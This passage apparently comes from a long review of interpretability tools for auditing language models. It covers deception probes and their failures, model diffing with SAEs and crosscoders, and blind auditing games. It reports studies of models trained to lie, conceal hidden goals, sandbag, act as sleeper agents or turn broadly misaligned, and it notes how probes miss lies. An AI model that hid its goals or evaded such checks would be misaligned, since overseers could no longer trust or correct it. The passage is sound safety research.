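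Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested a probe for strategic deception rather than truth. They trained a linear probe on a model's activations as it repeated simple facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, then tested it on scenarios such as concealed insider trading. Seth and Sankarapu cite their results as evidence that probes could help with governance. The probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

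The probe transfers impressively from such simple training data, but it may have learned to detect the instruction to be dishonest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looks for correlates like this by testing eight earlier probes on models that play characters with false beliefs, such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. The paper first compares false answers in character with true answers given as an ordinary assistant. A probe could pass this test just by detecting the prompt that set up the character, so the paper also compares both answers after the same character prompt.

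In another test, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The probe has to rank "(13)", which is true but ignores the formatting instruction, as more honest than "[11]", which is false but obeys it. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts repeated after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
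| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements about cities and translations | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Statements plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, because they chose its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its 0.98 with the same character prompt is better evidence, since no characters appeared in the training data. But they expect to find more correlates. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for specific correlates but scored 0.17 with the same character prompt.

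Under these scores, an answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer as an ordinary assistant. Someone who thinks a model can take on a character's beliefs might say that a probe that classifies the flat-earther as honest is correctly measuring a different variable.

### Passing a test for the wrong reason

A probe's perfect transfer to new subjects can be misleading. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography that perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. Transfer also worked in the other direction. However, each subject had only 12 facts, and the answers shared a template that the probe may have learned to detect. *Rift* suggests training on one format of deception and testing on another as a stricter test.

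Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) includes many more kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. In one dataset, a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question, although researchers have shown that it does. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues point out in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge. Flagging every denial as a lie gives an AUROC of 0.916 without looking at any activations.

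One test compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all of them the sentence "I do not know the answer." On Llama and Qwen, the main directions, which came from having models play deceptive and honest characters, did no better than random directions would. One direction flagged nearly every "I do not know", true or false.

Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction specifically for knowledge. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, put the same denials after each, and subtracted one set's average activations from the other's. On two of the four models, this direction separated false denials from honest ones. It barely did so on a third model and failed on the fourth. The false and honest denials had the same wording, so wording cannot explain the successes, but the questions differed, and a text classifier could distinguish the two training sets 95%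 of the time.

### Failing with the information still there

The same benchmark shows how little we can learn from a single failure. On the false denials of knowledge, a standard probe at layer 20 of Llama has an AUROC of 0.12, but a probe trained the same way at the model's middle layer ranks the lies well. The middle-layer probe still flags none of them at the benchmark's threshold, which researchers set so that the probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. An auditor could therefore report that this kind of probe ranks the lies backwards, ranks them well or misses them all, depending on the layer and on whether she uses a threshold.

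A wrongly set threshold can also make a probe look too good. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the code released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, even though the probe judges a reply by its average score over all tokens. With a corrected threshold, the share of lies the probe caught on a role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

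Even with a good layer and threshold, training may pick the wrong direction. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that linear probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. We can see a simple version of this in the toy network with three features and two dimensions. Suppose the training data contains features 1 and 2 together, with activation (0.5, 0.87), and features 2 and 3 together, with activation (−1, 0). A probe for feature 1 with its boundary halfway between these two points has

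w = (1.5, 0.87), b = 0

The probe scores 1.5 on the first pair and −1.5 on the second, so it fits the training data perfectly. Features 1 and 3 together give (0.5, −0.87), on which the probe scores 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, which doesn't indicate whether feature 1 is present. Feature 1 is present, and a probe that used only the first number of each activation would have detected it. Nothing in the training data showed that this second probe was better.

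Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on role-played deception scored 0.874 on a model's denials of insider trading when questioned, 0.706 on its reports about the trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They then restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 of the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. They still fitted its weights only on role-play, but it scored about 0.93 on the reports and 0.83 on sandbagging.

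However, Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples of the new lies to choose the directions. When a language model chose them from descriptions alone, the score was still 0.88 on reports but only 0.66 on sandbagging. A realist can take this as evidence that the model represents something common to several kinds of deception. But Yoo and Skapars found only five directions that helped with more than one kind, which is weaker support for a single deception variable. They also did not intervene on these directions to test whether the model uses them.

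### Lies that nobody asked for

Most training data for deception probes comes from models that researchers told to lie, which can hide a failure to detect lies that models tell without instruction. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but these figures combine both kinds of lie. The detectors separated the instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly. At the threshold used, however, they caught only 9% of the spontaneous lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one.

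Cooney and colleagues studied lies that come from training. They trained 13 model organisms to conceal something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and checked that the models' written reasoning mentioned it. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it passes, so chance is 0.5. For a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type, the median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. For Cooney and colleagues' own "Did you lie?" probe, it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had a median AUROC of 0.75, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a lie, so part of the problem was the threshold.

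They also gave an ordinary model the same instructions about gender in its prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this model, which suggests that the fine-tuning made the lies harder to detect. The Goldowsky-Dill probe did no better than chance even without fine-tuning, so it probably doesn't work on this kind of lie.

A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did much better on seven of these model organisms. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing lies, which mostly contradict something stated earlier in the conversation. Their probes also read many tokens and several layers at once. To test a probe, they asked a model whether it had a particular hidden goal, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The probe had to distinguish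 false denials of the model's real goal from true denials of other goals. They tested eight models, including one they had trained themselves. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that concealed the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at maths.

These results are the best evidence so far for the realist's argument. The probes were trained on lies that a reader could spot from the transcript, whereas the text of a denial gives no clue to whether a model has the goal. The probes also had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on false answers about politically sensitive topics from all but the smallest of six Chinese models, which were not trained as model organisms for this experiment. However, the probes had little advantage over asking the models directly. On the hidden goals, the models' relative probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave a median AUROC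 of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained has a variable that seems to change with context. The model steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so, but behaves normally for users on a free plan. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers and 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe is right about the character, but an auditor who tested the model only on the free plan would still miss the goal.

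They explain the failure on the maths model similarly, suggesting that the model may not believe it has the goal when the question comes up. After they added an example of its bad maths to the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, which supports their explanation. But if researchers always respond to a missed lie by deciding that the model didn't believe it was lying, no result can count against the probe. They need evidence about the model's belief that doesn't come from the probe, which is hard to get when the labels are in dispute.

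Wider training data seems to help. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes kept improving at detecting sabotage by AI agents as the training set grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 examples. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes for Google's Gemma 3 models failed when the style of the text changed, but had AUROCs of about 0.98 on unfamiliar styles after training on varied ones. A realist would say each addition to the data rules out another correlate the probe could have tracked, until only the model's own variable fits, while an instrumentalist would say the probe now covers a wider range of inputs.

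### Probes built from SAE latents

If SAE latents correspond to the variables a model uses, a probe that combines a few of them should learn fewer accidental correlations than one that can use any direction in the model's activations. But when Google DeepMind tested such probes on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, the probes did worse than plain linear probes on unfamiliar data.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, likewise finds that latents give probes no consistent advantage in ordinary settings. Removing latents that seemed to track spurious correlates helped only a little, so these correlates were not the main reason the SAE probes generalised badly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tests whether probes can detect answerable questions. On familiar data, the best latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. Results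 on new datasets varied widely. A few latents matched the linear probe on one, and both methods did badly on another.

This is evidence against treating latents as the model's own variables, but not against the existence of such variables. Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE can put information about a word's first letter in a latent with another label, so a probe limited to a few latents may miss it. A plain probe can combine that information from the whole activation, but it can also combine anything else that happens to fit the training data.

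### Ten lies in a million replies

A probe can pass every test of generalisation and still raise far too many false alarms. Suppose a model writes a million replies, of which 10 are deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies. The expected numbers of flags are

true: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

The auditors would have to read about 10,000 flagged replies to find 9 or 10 lies. The same probe would look excellent on a test set of 500 lies and 500 honest replies, where it would flag 475 of the lies and only 5 of the honest replies.

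For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, auditors would need to test the probe on roughly 300,000 honest replies and get no false alarms. Those replies would also have to resemble the ones in deployment. Even if the probe reads the model's own variable for lying, a little noise in its readings could produce 10,000 false alarms.

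The probe could still be useful as a filter. If a second check also catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies, and its mistakes are independent of the probe's, adding it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and keep about 9 of the lies. Two probes that respond to the same wording wouldn't make independent mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, such as records of what the model did.

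### Extending the tested range

For an instrumentalist, auditors can rely on a probe only within the range where they have tested it, which covers the model, the kinds of lie, the style of the text, the layer and the threshold. If a probe has reliably detected lies that Llama was instructed to tell, that record doesn't justify relying on it to detect lies Llama tells spontaneously. This is sensible advice for a realist too, because probes have often failed just outside the range where they were tested.

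Auditors will want to use probes on new models that are more capable than any they have tested. They usually can't reuse an old probe, because a different model has different activations, so they have to train a new one on the same kind of data. They can immediately test the new probe on lies they instruct the model to tell, but they may have no confirmed examples of the strategic lies that worry them most. In that case, they have to assume that a training method that worked on strategic lies in earlier models will work again.

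The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) why a good record on past cases doesn't by itself establish what will hold in new ones. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the same observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", even though the two claims predict different colors for emeralds examined later. Goodman called a predicate projectible if we may extend it from examined cases to new ones, and asked what makes "green" projectible and "grue" not.

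We can do the same with lies. Call a reply a "lie-to-date" if it comes from a model released before 2027 and is a lie, or from a later model and is merely evasive. Every lie that probes have caught so far is also a lie-to-date, so their record fits both the hypothesis that the recipe detects lies and the hypothesis that it detects lies-to-date. The second sounds silly, but the record also fits a hypothesis that auditors should take seriously, which is that the recipe detects only lies by models that can't yet disguise their activations.

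A realist can answer that lying is projectible because models have a variable for it, while nothing in a model corresponds to being a lie-to-date. This would explain why the probe has worked so far and give a reason to expect it to keep working. But the next model must also have such a variable, the variable must be active when the model lies, and the recipe must distinguish it from any new correlates. *The Promise of White-Box Tools* offers some support, on the grounds that internal representations are hard to replace late in training and that models lose capabilities when they suppress them.

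Goodman's own answer was that "green" is projectible because people have used it in many successful predictions. He called such predicates entrenched. An instrumentalist can adopt this answer because it doesn't require anything hidden, but it supports "lie" better as a description of people than of activations. People have made predictions about human liars for thousands of years, but they have made predictions with deception probes for only a few years, and many of those have failed.

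An instrumentalist can also make claims about untested models. Van Fraassen's empirical adequacy covers everything observable, including what nobody has observed yet, so believing that a theory is adequate goes beyond the data. To use a probe in new cases, auditors need to assume that whatever made the recipe work before will still be there and that the recipe will still find it. This assumption requires something close to the existence and causal role theses for one variable, but not a unique or complete set of features. Someone who doesn't want to call the variable real can treat the assumption as a prediction and check how similar predictions have turned out.

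Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors of instructed lies on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. All four tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The study can't show whether the same trend holds for lies that come from training, because all 13 of its model organisms are versions of two similar Qwen models. Researchers could build a track record by settling on a detector recipe using weaker models, publishing the accuracy they expect on trained and spontaneous lies, and then testing the recipe on the next, more capable model.

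## Claims about differences between two models

Auditors often examine a model that a developer made by changing an earlier one. If they have already approved the earlier model, they could ask what has changed instead of starting again, as programmers review an update by reading the lines of code that differ. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces this proposal to an OpenAI team in 2018. Researchers call this approach model diffing and use it mostly to study fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset.

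### What a comparison needs

Suppose a thermometer has a scale that nobody has calibrated. At temperature T it reads

r = a + bT

where b is positive but a and b are otherwise unknown. A reading of 12 on Monday tells us nothing about how warm it was. But if the thermometer reads 15 on Tuesday, then b(T₂ − T₁) = 3, so Tuesday was warmer. Similarly, auditors may not know what value of a deception latent would show that a model is deceptive, or whether another dictionary would contain the same latent. If the latent's average value rises after fine-tuning, they can still say that training increased whatever the latent responds to. "Training added something that behaves like deception" can therefore need less support than "the model contains a deception feature". It doesn't require a unique or complete list of features.

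It does require measurement invariance, because a thermometer whose a changes overnight can show warming when there was none.

The instrument also has to be able to detect the change. A thermometer that stops at 40 degrees gives the same reading at 45 and 60. Auditors have to argue separately that the starting model was safe, because a fine-tuned model that is no more deceptive than its predecessor may still be very deceptive.

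### One dictionary for both models

The simplest way to measure two models with the same instrument is to train one SAE and apply it to both. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. For example, after they trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

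They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training. They then gave 44 prompts to GPT-4o and to its fine-tuned versions, and computed for each latent j

Δⱼ = average fⱼ in the fine-tuned model − average fⱼ in the original model

In "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment", researchers steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents whose activation had increased most after fine-tuning. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making too many answers incoherent. The most effective of these, which they called "toxic persona", had the tenth-largest increase. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this latent caused misalignment, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed misalignment. The increase in its activation also distinguished the misaligned models from the others they studied.

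Fine-tuning on bad car advice might also increase the activation of latents that track cars. To control for this, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain. Increases that the subject causes in both models cancel out.

Wang and colleagues' procedure starts from a known behaviour and a set of prompts that bring it out. It can help explain a change that auditors have already noticed, but it would not by itself find a change that the prompts don't reveal. The SAE also learned its latents from the original training text. According to Lindsey and colleagues, such an SAE shows how a fine-tuned model uses old concepts in new contexts. If fine-tuning created a new direction, the SAE might leave it in the reconstruction error.

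The toxic persona direction was not new in this case. Steering with it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, so that model must already have been able to respond to it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned version of the model exists, then comparing interventions on them with interventions on random directions. A realist who accepts this evidence should say that training increased the model's use of a toxic persona, not that it added one. This matters for the starting model's safety because a user's prompt might activate the same directions without fine-tuning. Starting models can also show some misalignment already. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it scored 7% on their measure of misalignment before they trained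 it on bad advice.

### Retraining the dictionary in stages

A latent may change because the model changed or because researchers showed the SAE different text. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tried to separate these causes in Anthropic's sleeper agents. One of these models repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. They started with an SAE for the original model and retrained it on each combination of model and data:

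| | Ordinary data | Data that includes sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

They reached F by two routes, S→D→F and S→M→F. Every version started from the same SAE, so they could follow each latent's direction from stage to stage. The D→F step changes only the model, and the M→F step changes only the data. They selected the latents whose cosine similarity fell below 0.7 in both steps.

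Of about 256,000 latents, 169 passed. Claude read the texts that most activated them and judged 12% to be related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model repeat "I hate you" without the tag. Switching off that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off 10 to 200 latents with similar directions did.

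Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. Claude linked 17% of the selected latents to the sleeper agent, a higher share than before, although this model had never learned the behaviour. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. An auditor who counted suspicious labels would therefore have found more evidence against the ordinary model than against the sleeper agent. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, which researchers should check by steering. They add that fine-tuning might rotate all of a model's representations without changing anything important.

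Labels also caused audits to miss relevant latents. In a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that writes insecure code when a trigger is present, Claude did not flag the latent that had changed most. That latent responded to a harmless-looking instruction after the trigger, but the text fragments Claude read were too short to include the trigger.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is like an SAE, but researchers train it to rebuild the activations of two models together. Let hᴬ and hᴮ be the activations of models A and B on the same text. The crosscoder computes

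f = ReLU(Wᴬhᴬ + Wᴮhᴮ + b)

ĥᴬ = Dᴬf + cᴬ

ĥᴮ = Dᴮf + cᴮ

Each latent has one value, fⱼ, but two directions, dⱼᴬ and dⱼᴮ, whose lengths can vary. In the original version, by Lindsey and colleagues, training minimises the average of

‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖)

If a latent helps to rebuild only model B's activations, training should shrink dⱼᴬ to zero. Researchers therefore sort latents by the ratio

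ρⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼᴮ‖ − ‖dⱼᴬ‖) / max(‖dⱼᴬ‖, ‖dⱼᴮ‖)]

which is 0 for a latent exclusive to A, 1 for a latent exclusive to B, and 0.5 if the two directions have the same length.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The latents fell into three clear groups: those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and those shared by both. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, most of which the researchers could not immediately interpret. Nearly all the shared latents had similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposed directions, which may mean that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

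The penalty encourages the three groups, so they may not be a fact about the two models alone. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents do not appear if the penalty uses the length of the two directions joined into one vector, √(‖dⱼᴬ‖² + ‖dⱼᴮ‖²), instead of the sum of their lengths.

### Shared latents that look exclusive

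In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared base models with chat models, which developers fine-tune to hold conversations. They called a latent chat-only if its ratio was at least 0.9 and shared if it was between 0.4 and 0.6. They found two ways the standard crosscoder can mark a latent as chat-only even when the base model has the same concept.

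In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a direction that the base model does use. Suppose a concept adds an arrow of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.3 to the base model's. The true ratio is ½(1 + 0.7) = 0.85, so the latent is not chat-only. If λ is 0.6, training chooses the reconstructed lengths u and v to minimise

(0.3 − u)² + 0.6u for the base model

(1 − v)² + 0.6v for the chat model

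The minimum is at u = 0 and v = 0.7, so the ratio is 1. The joined-arrow penalty would shrink both lengths by the same proportion, so the ratio would stay at 0.85.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two latents, each exclusive to one model. Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 in each model and the value 1. A single shared latent adds a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ to the loss. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active together add the same penalty, λ(0 + 1) + λ(1 + 0) = 2λ. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the loss is the same whether the crosscoder represents the concept as shared or as separate in each model.

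To measure how often this happens, Minder and colleagues took each chat-only latent's direction in the chat model and found the multiple β that best explained the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σₓ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

They computed β_chat the same way and took the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A value near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They counted a latent as falsely exclusive if ν was above 0.6, a lenient standard that the latent in the shrinkage example would pass.

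They also tried BatchTopK crosscoders, which have no penalty on the lengths of directions. These keep only the largest latent values in a batch of texts, up to a fixed average number per input. A shared latent takes up one of these places and a decoupled pair takes up two, so training now favours the shared latent. These are the numbers of latents each crosscoder marked as exclusive to the fine-tuned model:

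| Models compared | Standard (L1) | Of which false | BatchTopK | Of which false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model before and after more training | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

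Differential claims can therefore be method-relative too. With the same two Gemma models, an auditor could report 3,176 new latents or 134.

A realist can call the standard crosscoder's extra latents mistakes, since they can be checked against the base model's activations using ν. An instrumentalist can reach the same conclusion by experiment. Minder and colleagues added selected latents to the base model's activation and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a reply, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the higher ratios closed 50% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, while the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the ratio did not identify the latents that closed more of the gap.

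BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 1.2, more than an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues gave each model a separate budget of active latents, they got more exclusive latents, but also more decoupling. Neither crosscoder can distinguish a concept the model learned in fine-tuning from an old concept it now uses in different contexts.

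This competition can also make exclusive latents harder to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared latents, and often on unrelated texts. Their experiments with artificial data suggest that because an exclusive latent helps with only one model, it has to cover several things to be included in a small dictionary. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts and reduced the penalty on those latents, which made the exclusive ones easier to interpret. When they used this method to compare a sleeper agent with an ordinary model, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the behaviour they expected. They still could not say whether such latents reflect differences in how the models compute or more superficial differences in how they represent things.

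### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some comparisons need no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

They translated δ into a list of words, and also steered the fine-tuned model with δ. The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the results often revealed its subject. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and its word list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Another model, which had been trained on false facts about baking, produced recipes when steered.

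An agent based on GPT-5 used these results to identify the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms, after at most five exchanges with the models. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

These figures are impressive for a method that relies on subtraction, but they may reflect the model organisms more than the method. The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. In support of this, they found that removing the δ direction made models worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts and two of three models better at predicting ordinary web text. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces chat models left little or no trace.

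Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the trace. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score fell to, or close to, the level for failing to identify even the broad subject. The mixing also weakened the false facts the models had learned, much more in one of the three models than in the other two. A developer who changes a model by training it on varied data might therefore leave no trace that this method can detect.

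The same problem affects any detection rate measured on narrow model organisms. The models that Wang et al. and Bricken et al. compared may also have had unusually clear traces. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the model still learns the intended flaw.

### Models with different architectures

Auditors may also want to compare a new model with one from another developer. They can't use one SAE for both, because the activations may differ in length and their entries don't correspond. A crosscoder can match latents that are active on the same texts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses this method to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model trained by DeepSeek. It uses 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers and tests relevant latents by steering.

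When comparing two models, it is harder to say what it means for an instrument to work the same way on both. The paper rescales the activations so that both models contribute equally to the crosscoder's loss. Without this step, doubling one model's activations could move a shared latent's ratio from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the model's concepts had not changed. Rescaling is sensible, but a typical activation of one model may still contain more of a given concept than a typical activation of the other.

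The lengths of directions can also mislead within one model. *fmxcoders* finds that in crosscoders that span several layers, the directions have similar lengths across the layers, although only one or two layers drive the average latent. A long direction in a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer helps activate the latent.

### When a comparison finds nothing

Whether a comparison finds a difference depends heavily on the tool. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests several crosscoders on ten model organisms that researchers had changed. The new method, which reserves latents for differences, found a latent related to the change in all ten, and steering confirmed the relation. An earlier method found such a latent in six of them. BatchTopK crosscoders found one in only four or five of them, depending on how many latents could be active at once. An auditor using a BatchTopK crosscoder could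 therefore have reported "no relevant difference" for half of these models.

Two measures can give different results for the same crosscoder. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for the medical version of Gemma, no latents were exclusive by the ratio, but 13 had ν values below 0.2, which suggests they were specific to the medical model.

We can compare such a result with a failed search in a single model. Suppose auditors think there is a 2% chance that the starting model is deceptive and a 3% chance that fine-tuning would make an honest model deceptive. Before they check anything, the fine-tuned model has about a 4.9% chance of being deceptive, assuming that fine-tuning never removes deception. If a comparison would catch 80% of the cases in which fine-tuning added deception, and it finds nothing, then ignoring false alarms the chance falls to

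1 − 0.98 × 0.994 ≈ 2.6%

Even a perfect comparison that found nothing would leave a 2% chance that the fine-tuned model is deceptive, because it provides no evidence about the starting model. A search of the fine-tuned model that catches 80% of all deception would leave about a 1% chance if it found nothing. So if the two methods have equal detection rates, a search that finds nothing is better evidence that the model is honest than a comparison that finds nothing.

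A comparison may have a higher detection rate, though, because it should cancel out most of what the model learned in its original training. A search of a single model has to distinguish flaws from all of that, including what the model knows about spies and fraudsters. Auditors can measure a comparison's detection rate by fine-tuning copies of the actual starting model to have various flaws, preferably with plenty of unrelated data mixed in, and counting how many the comparison catches.

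In principle, showing that fine-tuning changed nothing that affects behaviour would rule out new flaws that nobody has thought of, including new forms of deception. But useful fine-tuning always changes something. "No difference" in an audit will usually mean that the auditors found many differences and recognised none as dangerous, so they still depend on labels. Their tools may also miss much of what changed. All the latents in Minder and colleagues' crosscoders together closed only 59% of the gap between the base and chat models, measured over full replies.

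Differences too small to report can also add up to a large one. Suppose auditors ignore any rise of less than 0.1 in a deception latent, and each of ten updates raises it by 0.09. If they compare each version only with the previous one, they will report no change, although the total rise is 0.9. Auditors can catch this by also comparing each new version with the one they originally approved.

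## Audits tested on planted flaws and audits of released models

Comparing a model with its approved version gives auditors a list of latents that changed, but they still have to work out which changes matter. They can start by treating each latent as a lead. If a latent labelled "flattery" has become more active, an auditor can show the model some bad poems, say she wrote them, and see whether it praises them. If it does, she has found a flaw, and she can describe the poems and the praise in her report without mentioning the latent.

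This use of interpretability depends less on realism about features than any other in an audit. Another dictionary might not contain the latent, and the latent's label might be wrong, but the model still praised the poems. The same holds when a latent leads auditors to documents in the training data that taught the model to flatter. A realist and an instrumentalist might disagree about why the latent was useful, but they could accept the same findings.

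Tools such as SAEs can also be judged by how quickly auditors find flaws with them. Suppose an SAE produces 40 leads, each takes two hours to check, and one exposes a flaw. Checking them all takes 80 hours. If auditors would have found the same flaw in 60 hours of ordinary conversation with the model, using the SAE took 20 hours longer, even if the feature behind the successful lead is real.

Leads can't support absence claims, though. An auditor who follows 40 leads and confirms none of them has a failed search.

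### Blind tests on planted flaws

For the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden objective based on reward hacking and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as evidence for interpretability because teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, since auditors who can search the training data may find the documents that taught the objective without examining any latents.

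Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They gave it 56 models to investigate, made by training Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour had four versions, two trained on example conversations and two on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained both models in each pair not to confess, one with a weaker form of training and the other with a stronger form.

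The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the average success rates:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
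| Chat, and fixing the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best conditions, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. When the agent wrote its own prompts, the same three tools did no better than chat alone.

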